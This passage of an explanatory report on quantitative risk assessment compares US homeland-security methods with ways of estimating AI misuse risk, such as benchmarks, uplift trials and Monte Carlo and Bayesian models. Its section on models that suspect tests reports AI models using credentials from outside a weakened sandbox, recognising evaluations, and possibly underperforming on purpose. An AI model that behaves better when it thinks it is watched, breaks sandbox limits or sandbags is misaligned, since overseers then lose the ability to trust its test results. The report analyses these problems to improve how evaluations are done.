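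The reader also needs to know how the organizers chose the experts, how many took part and how many declined. Some panels are very small. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), for example, describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. That is enough to discover what people disagree about, but replacing one or two participants could move the median. The report should also identify any estimates supplied by language models.

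The organizers should publish every estimate, without names if necessary, along with the reasons for the highest and lowest. They should also show how the same experts did on test questions and explain why those questions resemble the real one. If no such questions exist, they should call the estimate untested.

Finally, the reader should check whether the decision would change within the range of the experts' answers. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people. At the median estimate of 0.3 percent, it saves an expected 150 lives a year, at less than $7 million each. US agencies often accept costs of more than $10 million per life saved, so they would probably approve it. But a quarter of the forecasters gave an estimate of 0.005 percent or less. At 0.005 percent, the safeguard saves an expected 2.5 lives a year, at $400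 million each. An official who sees only the median would probably approve the safeguard without learning that a quarter of the estimates count against it.

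## Turning test results into estimates of real-world danger

Assessors use experts' estimates, but they also count chemicals, score fences and test AI models. The result is usually a proxy measure, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk itself.

Proxies can work well. Doctors use blood pressure to judge the chance of a heart attack because researchers have tracked how often heart attacks follow each reading in many thousands of patients. Nobody has collected equivalent evidence for terrorism or severe AI risk. An analyst may choose a proxy knowing its limits, but the officials who receive the result often see only the number and treat it as the risk itself.

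### Population, casualties and fences

FEMA's grant formulas fixed vulnerability at one and gave threat little weight, so an applicant's score depended mostly on its population. FEMA staff told the National Research Council committee that recipients found this fairly acceptable. It may have been a reasonable way to distribute money, since an attack on a large city can hurt more people.

But FEMA could not use the scores to see whether the grants were working. If a city used its grant to become harder to attack, its vulnerability stayed at one and its score did not change. A new plot by domestic extremists would not have changed the score either, because FEMA had counted only foreign terrorist groups and those they inspired. The committee advised FEMA to say openly that population density was the main basis for the grants.

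DHS had a more complete procedure on paper for the chemical program. Any site that held more than a set quantity of any of 322 listed chemicals had to fill in an online survey. DHS was then supposed to consider threat, vulnerability and consequence when it assigned each high-risk site to one of the four tiers.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) found that DHS based the tiers mainly on consequence, counting only human casualties. About 90 percent of the roughly 3,500 sites with a final tier were given one because someone might steal a chemical, and DHS did not estimate threat for these sites. For the rest, it used five-year-old threat data. Site owners had answered many questions about guards, access and computer security, but DHS ignored the answers when it assigned tiers. Nobody had checked them, and officials had noticed that owners tended to overstate or understate their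 weaknesses.

DHS had good reason to distrust those answers. Leaving them out, however, meant treating every site as equally vulnerable, which was certainly wrong.

The casualty estimates also depended on what owners reported. In 2015 GAO took a random sample of 475 sites and recalculated how far a cloud of toxic gas could spread and still cause serious injury. From this sample, it estimated that about 4,200 of the nearly 37,000 sites that had filled in the survey had misreported this distance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2,800 to 5,800.

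GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) describes how DHS then rebuilt its method. DHS commissioned a peer review, acted on most of its 44 recommendations, developed a model of economic losses and began checking owners' figures. By February 2018 it had used the new method to reassess almost all the sites in the program. The figures imply that 2,776 of these already had a tier. Of those, 1,001 kept their tier, 1,345 moved to a different one and 430 lost their high-risk status. DHS also assigned a tier to 889 sites that had not had one.

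Some of these sites had changed the chemicals they held. But three of the four main causes DHS gave were changes in how it modeled consequences. If the new tiers were right, many sites had spent years under the wrong requirements.

Even after this work, DHS did not know how much safer the program had made anyone. Its new performance metric compared the security measures in a site's first plan with those in the approved plan. GAO pointed out that this did not show how much the site's vulnerability fell once the measures were in place.

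The experts who scored security measures at other infrastructure gave a high metal fence with barbed wire 71 points and a six-foot wooden fence 13. The DHS staff who presented these scores to the National Research Council committee could not say whether the ratio of 71 to 13 meant anything for vulnerability. The metal fence might stop about five times as many intruders or delay them about five times as long, or the experts might just have thought it was much better.

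Neither score would help the owner of the bus depot calculate the benefit of a fence, which depends on how far it would lower the 40 percent chance that an intruder gets in. Scores like these can also distort spending. The two scores covered only physical security, and the committee worried that this could draw attention away from more important weaknesses. A manager who wants a higher score will buy a better fence, even if the site's real problem is that it has no plan for reopening after an attack.

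### From a benchmark score to harm

An AI model that answers 71 percent of a set of biology questions correctly gets more than five times as many right as one that answers 13 percent, but it is not necessarily five times as dangerous, and it may not be dangerous at all.

Touzet and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A tank of chlorine, for example, is a source of risk, but the risk also depends on who might attack the tank, what protects it and who lives nearby. Moving the tank from a desert to a city would raise the risk without changing the tank. According to GAO, 89 million people lived or worked near a US facility with high-risk chemicals in 2025. That figure is a good indication of how many people could be exposed, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

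The risk from an AI model likewise changes when its developer starts checking customers' identities, a hospital fixes its software or a new terrorist group forms, even though the model's abilities stay the same.

To get from a benchmark score to an estimate of harm, an assessor has to make an assumption at every step:

| Step | What the assessor assumes |
|---|---|
| From a score to an ability | The questions measure the ability they are meant to measure, and the model did not see the answers in training |
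| From the model to the system people use | The testers gave the model tools and instructions as good as an attacker would |
| From the system to a person | The person can ask useful questions, spot wrong answers and carry out the right ones |
| From a trial to a real attempt | The attacker has similar time, money and materials, and the need for secrecy makes little difference |
| From one attempt to a yearly number | The assessor knows how many people would try, and whether AI would change that number |
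| From an attack to harm | The targets, defenses and emergency response are as the assessor expects |

The first two steps are already difficult. Touzet and colleagues note that performance on one benchmark probably reflects several abilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that assessors should examine the whole AI system, including its tools, interface and the software that lets it act, because people seldom use a model alone. A model may fail a task when it can only write text but complete it when it can also search the web and run programs.

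In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that some capabilities may appear only once people are using a system. They also criticize AI safety evaluations for seldom documenting their assumptions. If one of those assumptions is false, the whole assessment may be invalid, and readers who have only the score can't check them.

How much a higher score raises the risk also depends on which part of an attack the benchmark covers. Suppose an attack has three steps, which an attacker has a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of completing, for a 4.5 percent chance of completing all three. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises the total to 5 percent, while one that raises the last step from 10 to 20 percent doubles it to 9 percent. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark of the first step and hardly change the risk.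 This could well happen, because the easiest steps to write questions about are those that textbooks already explain, and attackers may need the least help with those.

In Murray and colleagues' method, experts use their judgment to estimate the missing probabilities, so the model turns a measured score into an opinion about what that score means.

An assessor can learn more from a low score than from a high one. Nobody can release a chemical from a site that doesn't have it, and a model that really can't do any part of a task can't help anyone else do it. DHS used its quantity limits this way, to determine which sites had to report. When it examined 29,195 of those sites with its revised method, it judged only 12 percent to be high-risk. Developers can likewise use the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks to identify which models need a closer look, but the thresholds don't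 measure how large the risk is once a model has passed one.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial replaces some of these assumptions with a measurement. Organizers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The group without the model should at least have internet access, as a real attacker would.

One of the best-designed trials is the laboratory trial that forecasters had tried to predict, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They published their plan in advance, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and kept the investigators from knowing which participants had AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with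 up to 13 hours for the longest. The comparison group again had internet access.

Developers also run trials. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Although the trial involved ordinary software work rather than an attack, it is a useful check on the assumption that a model with high test scores makes people more productive.

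| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Completed all core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times the success rate (95% interval 0.2 to 2.8) |
| Zhang and colleagues, novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | | | 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
| Anthropic, small groups | Average score for a written plan | 25% ± 13 points | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 times the score |
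| METR, 16 programmers | Time per task | | | 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%) |

(The interval for the laboratory trial is a standard approximation from the counts, which were five successes among 76 people and four among 77.)

AI helped people much more with written work than with physical work. This may be because laboratory work depends heavily on manual skill, which novices can't easily get from a chatbot. But the trials also used different models and different definitions of success. Participants in the laboratory had to complete every core task to count as successful, while participants in the other biology trials could get credit for partial answers.

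On less strict measures, the laboratory trial suggests a small benefit. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

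The trial therefore could not rule out that AI made a difference. It would probably have missed even a doubling of the rate of full success. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. A doubling would matter to a risk assessor because it would double the expected harm if everything else stayed the same.

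Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. The novices were evidently failing to get the models' best answers, or were overruling correct ones. A benchmark score for the model alone would have overstated what these users could do. With more skill, or a system that needs less guidance, users might do as well as the model alone.

Anthropic's result is weaker evidence about real attacks because its graders judged written plans, which can score well and still fail in practice. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 2.5. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the result went against that interest. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out the level of danger at which its policy called for stronger safeguards, and it adopted them.

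The METR trial also gives assessors a reason not to rely on what users report. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. After the trial, they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent, although it had slowed them down.

All these trials measure an average effect, but the risk may come mainly from a few unusually capable people. A trial with novices shows little about how much AI would help someone with years of training, who may need no help with most steps but a great deal of help with one.

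### What a result for an older model shows about a newer one

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in early 2026, developers had released better models than the ones in the trial. This will happen with almost any trial that takes months to prepare, run and analyze.

METR's follow-up shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from its first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI. The interval ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, but the best estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup in about a year.

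METR also had trouble keeping a fair comparison. Some programmers did not submit certain tasks for the trial because they were no longer willing to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial understated AI's benefit. Trials of dangerous tasks will face a similar problem as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and office software, because the comparison group will hardly be able to avoid it.

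A null result for an older model is evidence about that model, with those users and that amount of time. It can't set a limit on what a newer model would do, but it may show what held people back. If the novices in the laboratory failed mostly because they had unsteady hands, a model that answers questions better would not help them much. If they failed because they misunderstood instructions or could not tell what had gone wrong, a newer model might help a lot, especially if it can look at photographs of their work. The organizers should record why participants failed as well as how many did.

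A positive result stays relevant for longer than a negative one. If an older model without safeguards made novices much more successful, a more capable one without safeguards will probably do so too. An assessor can treat the old figure as a rough minimum if the comparison group and the defenses have not changed.

Benchmarks are useful here because they are easy to repeat. A developer can give the older and newer models the same questions under the same conditions. If the newer model does no better on a broad set of tests related to the task, the old trial is still reasonable evidence. If it does much better, the null result no longer supports a claim that the new model is safe, and the developer should run a new trial or assume some uplift. This comparison only requires measuring whether one model is more capable than another, which is much easier than measuring how much harm either would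 cause.

### Models that suspect a test

Behavior is harder to measure when the subject knows it is being measured. DHS inspectors telephoned chemical sites before inspections to help them prepare. GAO reported that DHS carried out 3,553 compliance inspections between fiscal year 2014 and May 2018 and ordered corrective action after only two. Officials attributed the low number to their cooperative approach. They may have been right, but an announced inspection shows how a site performs when it expects inspectors. This matters little when checking a fence, which will still be there the next day, but more when checking whether guards inspect badges on an ordinary night.

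Tests of AI models also differ in whether they measure what a model can do or what it tends to do. A model can't fake a correct answer to a hard problem, but if it can tell that it is being tested, it can behave better than it would in use.

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and put the model in it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for another recent model, Opus 5.5, and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

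Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

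The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent could mean that Anthropic had made the model better behaved, that the model had become better at recognizing tests, or both. A short formula shows why the test result alone can't settle this. If a model suspects a test in a share s of the runs, then

Measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model behaves badly in 3.1 percent of test runs and suspects a test in 96 percent of all test runs. (These figures for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests, so combining them is only an illustration.) If suspicion makes no difference, the rate of bad behavior in runs without suspicion is also 3.1 percent. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the bad behavior comes from the other 4 percent of runs, and the rate there is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78 percent. The measured rate is consistent with either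 of these rates and with any rate between them.

Looking only at the runs in which the model suspected nothing would address this problem, but it would leave only 40 of 1,000 runs. If the model behaved well in all 40, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it behaved well in 1,000 runs without suspicion, the limit would be about 0.3 percent. The 40 runs may also be unusual, for example because they involved simple tasks with little opportunity to misbehave.

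A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it otherwise would. The 96 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it wonders about tests just as often when a customer is using it, it can't use that suspicion to treat customers differently. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability by mixing test transcripts with real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92, though models have improved since then.

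A model's written suspicions of being tested are a proxy for what it has detected, since it may recognize a test without mentioning it. If a developer trained a model to stop mentioning tests, the measured suspicion would fall even though the model could still recognize them.

Researchers can do more than count such remarks. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal activity linked to test awareness in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran its behavior tests again. Bad behavior increased in some cases, which suggests that the model's good results had partly depended on recognizing the tests. Developers can also build tests from records of real use, which makes the tests harder for a model to recognize. They can also compare test results with how often they find the same behavior when monitoring real use.

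Test awareness can also lower a model's scores on tests of ability, but it can't raise them, so a high score is still evidence of ability. A model with a reason to seem harmless could give wrong answers on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model may have recognized the test. This weakens the case of developers who rely on low scores to show that a model is safe.

### Which tests support which claims

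A risk report should match each claim to a test that could have shown it to be false.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | A clear success on a realistic version of the task | Shows nothing about how often anyone would attempt it |
| The model can't do the task | Repeated failure by the whole system, after skilled testers tried to get its best performance | Better tools may appear later, or the model may have held back |
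| The model gives novices little help | A randomized trial with an internet-only group, large enough to detect an effect that would matter | Applies to the models and people tested |
| A new model is no more capable than an old one | The same broad set of tests on both, with equal effort | The tests may miss a new ability |
| The model behaves safely in use | Behavior tests that report suspicion, together with monitoring of real use | Rare behavior, or behavior that the model hides |
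| The risk of serious harm is below a stated limit | None of these tests alone | Also needs estimates of attempts, defenses and harm |

How many people a trial of novices needs depends on the decision it will inform. A developer that would add safeguards if AI doubled novices' success should calculate, before the trial starts, how many participants it needs to detect a doubling. If it can't recruit that many, it should report the largest effect consistent with the results. For the laboratory trial, that is a success rate 2.8 times as high with AI, which is far less reassuring than "no significant difference".

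## Combining the estimates into a measure of risk

Once an assessor has a number for each part of a risk, the natural next step is to multiply them. This can work well for floods, because the timing of a flood doesn't depend on how vulnerable people are to it. It can give badly wrong results when the parts depend on each other, as they usually do in terrorism and in the misuse of AI.

### Why the product of averages can mislead

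Suppose a cash depot holds $1 million on half of all nights and $9 million on the other half, and its owner hires extra guards for the $9 million nights. A robber who doesn't know the schedule is equally likely to come on either kind of night.

| | Ordinary night | Guarded night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (V) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss if it succeeds (C) | $1 million | $9 million | $5 million |
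| Expected loss per attempt | $0.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.3 million |

Multiplying the average chance of success by the average loss gives $2.5 million per attempt, almost twice the true figure of $1.3 million. Suppose a nearby jewelry shop would lose $2 million in every attempt. An analyst who multiplies averages will tell the police to protect the depot first, although the shop's average loss per attempt is higher.

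The general rule is

E(V × C) = E(V) × E(C) + Cov(V, C)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it is −$1.2 million. If the owner had put the extra guards on the wrong nights, it would be +$1.2 million and the expected loss would be $3.7 million, so the same shortcut would understate the risk by about a third. Threat can depend on the other factors too. A robber who learns the schedule will come on the guarded nights, which pay more on average, raising the expected loss per attempt to $1.8 million.

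*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists the failure to adjust for such correlations among the formula's fundamental limitations. Cox also objects that the risks calculated for separate targets can't always be added to get the total risk. If two power lines supply a hospital and either one is enough, losing a single line does no harm. An analyst who assesses each line separately will find no risk, though losing both could be a disaster. Cox further objects that the scores don't show where spending would reduce risk the most. A million dollars might remove a tenth of the risk at the highest-scoring site but half of the risk at the second-highest.

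The formula gives the right answer if the analyst defines consequence as the average loss from attacks that succeed. At the cash depot, four out of five successful robberies happen on ordinary nights, so that average is 0.8 × $1 million + 0.2 × $9 million = $2.6 million. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of success gives the correct $1.3 million. The National Research Council committee accepted that analysts could in principle estimate the terms this way and still multiply them. But it pointed out that multiplication cannot easily represent feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes another. Even with floods, better levees can encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails.

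DHS was poorly placed to fix this because its analysts often estimated threat, vulnerability and consequence separately, for different purposes and with different assumptions. In many cases the committee could not work out how anyone would combine the three estimates. An analyst estimating the loss at the cash depot has to know which robberies succeed, and one in another office who knows only what is in the vault will estimate $5 million.

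### Risk matrices

Many organizations avoid the multiplication by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a color, and managers address red risks first, then yellow, then green. The National Research Council committee cited simple examples from Cox showing that the formulas behind such grids can produce nonsensical advice.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a likelihood above 50 percent counts as high, as does damage above $5 million. Risks that are high on both scales are red, those low on both are green, and the rest are yellow.

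| Likelihood | Damage | Color | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.5 million | Yellow | $0.35 million |
| 60% | $1.5 million | Yellow | $0.90 million |
| 40% | $3.5 million | Green | $1.40 million |
| 30% | $4.5 million | Green | $1.35 million |
| 15% | $6 million | Yellow | $0.90 million |
| 5% | $7 million | Yellow | $0.35 million |

Both green risks are larger than every yellow one, so a manager who follows the colors will do worse than one who picks at random. The cause is again a negative correlation, since the more likely events on this list do less damage. That pattern is common because organizations tend to have many small accidents and few large ones.

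### Arithmetic on scores

TRAM, the risk software that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used, relies on ratings that have no natural units. To estimate how attractive a target is, experts rate it from 1 to 5 on qualities that terrorists might care about, such as potential casualties, economic impact and symbolic importance. They also give each quality a weight, which is their rating of how much terrorists care about it. The software multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by a similar score for deterrence.

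A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 3, but the scale doesn't define how much higher. Suppose experts rate a bridge 5 for casualties and 1 for economic impact, and a tunnel 4 and 3. With equal weights, the tunnel ranks higher, by 7 points to 6. But if each extra point stands for ten times as much harm, the same ratings put the bridge higher, by 10,001 to 1,100.

Multiplying several rough numbers also magnifies their errors. TRAM's vulnerability figure is the product of three estimates between 0 and 1, for access control, detection and interdiction. The National Research Council committee thought the choice between 0.5 and 0.6 on such a scale must be fairly arbitrary. If an expert could as easily choose either number for each estimate, the product could range from 0.125 to 0.216. TRAM scores emergency services by multiplying six ratings, for qualities such as staffing and training. Lowering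 all six of a fire service's ratings from 0.9 to 0.8 roughly halves its score, from 0.53 to 0.26.

The TRAM team showed the committee threat ratings with four significant figures, which is false precision because the evidence did not support that many digits. The contractors said they could estimate the uncertainty, but they normally interpreted it themselves and did not show it to the people using the results. The committee still found the rankings useful for thinking about risks and valued the discipline of working through the steps, though nobody had properly validated the model.

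DHS's vulnerability index, an average of experts' scores for fences, gates and other protections, had the same fault. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, a set of security improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which DHS described as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability".

The index, which evidently goes up as protection improves, rose by 31.06 percent. How much vulnerability fell depends on the index's scale. If vulnerability were 100 minus the index, it would have fallen by 34 percent, and if it were 200 minus the index, by 11 percent. The committee asked whether expected losses had dropped from $1 billion a year to $690 million, or expected casualties from 1,000 to 690, and could not tell.

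The committee also checked how much error the comparison could withstand. If each index could be wrong by 20 percent either way, the true values could be 63 for the first and 55 for the second, which would mean the region had become less secure. This assumes that the two errors go in opposite directions. If the same experts scored the region both times and were too generous both times, the order would stay the same. The check is therefore stronger evidence against reporting the indices to four digits than against the claim that security had improved. The committee noted that even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten.

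### The six-step method for AI misuse

The most developed quantitative method for assessing the risk of AI misuse, which Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, has six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possibilities. The nine in the cyberattack study range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
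2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success splits further into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what hackers do, such as getting into a network and moving through it.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents, crime data and expert review.
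4. Pick a benchmark that indicates how much AI could help with each factor. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an expected yearly loss.

The final calculation is

Yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

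The first two factors together make up threat, so this is still the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but with better-defined terms. Every factor has a natural unit, so readers don't have to guess what a score such as 52.48 means. Some of the old difficulties with dependence remain.

The sixth step also has to take account of how unsure the experts are. For each quantity, a computer finds a curve that matches an expert's range and is highest at the expert's best guess. Statisticians call this fitting a distribution. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as dollars they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

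Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, records the result and repeats the process. After many rounds, the results show the average yearly loss and how far the truth might plausibly be from it. More rounds make the distribution of results smoother but add no knowledge about attackers.

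In each round, all the values come from the same expert. Suppose an optimist gives 0.1 for each of two steps and a pessimist gives 0.5 for each. Multiplying each expert's values separately yields 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the two experts' values at each step before multiplying would yield 0.09. The method allows for one important kind of dependence between the estimates, since people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others.

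The spread of results describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. For the bus depot with an expected loss of $9,200 a year, a simulation might give a range from $3,000 to $30,000, but the loss in any single year would fall outside that range. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total where a few rare disasters cause much of the harm. They recommend modeling such disasters separately, which an assessor of catastrophic risk would have to do first.

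### What the cyberattack models found

In the results from October 2025, the best AI systems of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were even higher with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has advanced so much since then that the estimates for the hypothetical system may now be the better guide to current risk.

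No single factor explained the increases. The study gave each factor a share of the increase in proportion to the logarithm of its change. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the number of attackers would account for one third of the increase and the chance of success for two thirds. The factor with the largest share varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The study also found no consistent sign that AI helped beginners more than experts, or the reverse, so a safeguard aimed only at beginners could miss much of the added risk.

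Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language models used as estimators predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the shape of the curves also contributed. Suppose the estimate without AI has a best guess of 10 and a range from 5 to 100, which gives a mean of about 24. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of 12 and a range from 8 to 18, the mean is about 12. The best guess has gone up, but the calculated risk has halved because the second estimate leaves out the extreme cases. A reader should check whether the ranges narrowed before concluding that AI makes an attack less dangerous.

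Language models supplied the estimates of AI's effect in eight scenarios. For the ninth, ransomware against small companies, nine human experts also gave estimates. The language models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together magnifies such gaps. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70 percent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the study, the two groups' estimates of how much AI raised the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

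Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree. The models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, and they leave out defenders' responses. A developer would have to add limits on what attackers can use, as well as defenders' responses, before it could use the models to estimate how much its own safeguards help.

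### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps and each has a 50 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. If one hidden factor makes the steps all succeed or all fail together, the chance is 0.5, which is 16 times higher, even though the estimate for each step is the same.

Real attacks fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete any step 90 percent of the time, while the others manage it 10 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but the chance of completing all five is

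0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

This is more than nine times the answer for independent steps.

After their expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues reported that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping the malware escape detection.

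The cyberattack models are more careful than this. They use the chain rule of probability, which is always correct:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Each expert estimates the chance of success at a step given that the previous one succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough. They are right if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, the correct estimates are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. They rise because most of the attackers who get through the early steps are skilled. Their product is 0.295, the correct overall probability of success.

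But an expert has to make that adjustment mentally. Someone who pictures an average attacker at every step will answer 0.5 five times, and the combined probability will be 0.031 even though the formula allows for dependence. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting each scenario to one class of attacker, so skill varies less. They also link every estimate to a benchmark score, which captures how the steps become easier together as AI improves.

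The link between the chance of success and the number of attackers is weaker. More people will probably try an attack that usually works, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this directly. Both factors can rise with the benchmark score. But if companies improve their defenses and an analyst lowers the chance of success to match, the number of attackers in the model stays the same. DHS made much the same mistake in its bioterrorism assessment when it treated terrorists' choices as fixed inputs.

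An error in the AI tests could affect the estimates for every step at once. If testers fail to get a system's best performance, or the system deliberately does badly, all the estimates based on its scores will be too low. If five independent steps are each estimated to have a 0.5 chance of success but the true chance is 0.6, the chance of completing them all is about 2.5 times the estimate. Murray and colleagues expect that in a more complete model, uncertainty about the tests would matter more than any other input.

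Assuming independence sometimes overstates an attacker's chances. If there are two ways into a network and each works half the time, an attacker who tries both has a 75 percent chance if they are independent, but only 50 percent if the same flaw opens both. The error is more dangerous with layered safeguards, where it understates the attacker's chances. If a developer uses three filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, one request in 1,000 gets through when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when the same trick defeats all three.

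### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shows such dependence explicitly. For the attack above, it would have one node for the attacker's skill, with arrows to five nodes for the steps, and a table of probabilities at each node. When new evidence arrives, the computer updates the probabilities throughout the network. After an attacker completes the first step, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the chance of completing the other four steps is 59 percent.

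*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks whose final node might have four levels of risk, from low to intolerable. The probability of each level would depend on AI abilities, attackers' behavior, defenses and how people use the system. An analyst could also assume that the risk has become intolerable and calculate which causes are most likely.

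A network can combine opinions with data by treating an opinion as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of a phishing method at 20 percent, and the analyst decides to count this judgment as ten cases, two of them successes. If investigators then observe 12 successes in 30 real attempts, the new estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35 percent. The expert's guess matters less as real cases accumulate, but the estimate for an attack that has never happened depends entirely on it.

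Networks and Monte Carlo simulation differ less than Jackson and colleagues suggest. They prefer networks partly because simulation typically needs historical data, but Murray and colleagues ran simulations on expert opinion and also represented their scenarios as Bayesian networks. The two proposals differ mainly in purpose. Murray and colleagues aim to calculate yearly losses from particular attacks, while Jackson and colleagues aim to monitor whether a system is approaching a threshold.

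Networks also have limits. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024. The arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Someone also has to keep both the arrows and the numbers up to date. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing, which is a sensible place to start because it happens constantly and leaves data, but the same kind of diagram for a loss of control would rest almost entirely on opinion.

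### Bands and verbal ratings

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for new or very rare events, assessors should estimate likelihood and severity only to within broad bands, such as a factor of ten. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, it sorts risks into ten levels, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. The suggested formula for likelihood is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | it exists) × P(harm | misuse)

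Each term is conditional on the one before, so the terms can be multiplied. Bands avoid the false precision of the Chicago index, but they become proportionally wider when multiplied. If an assessor can say only that each of the three terms is between 1 and 10 percent, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

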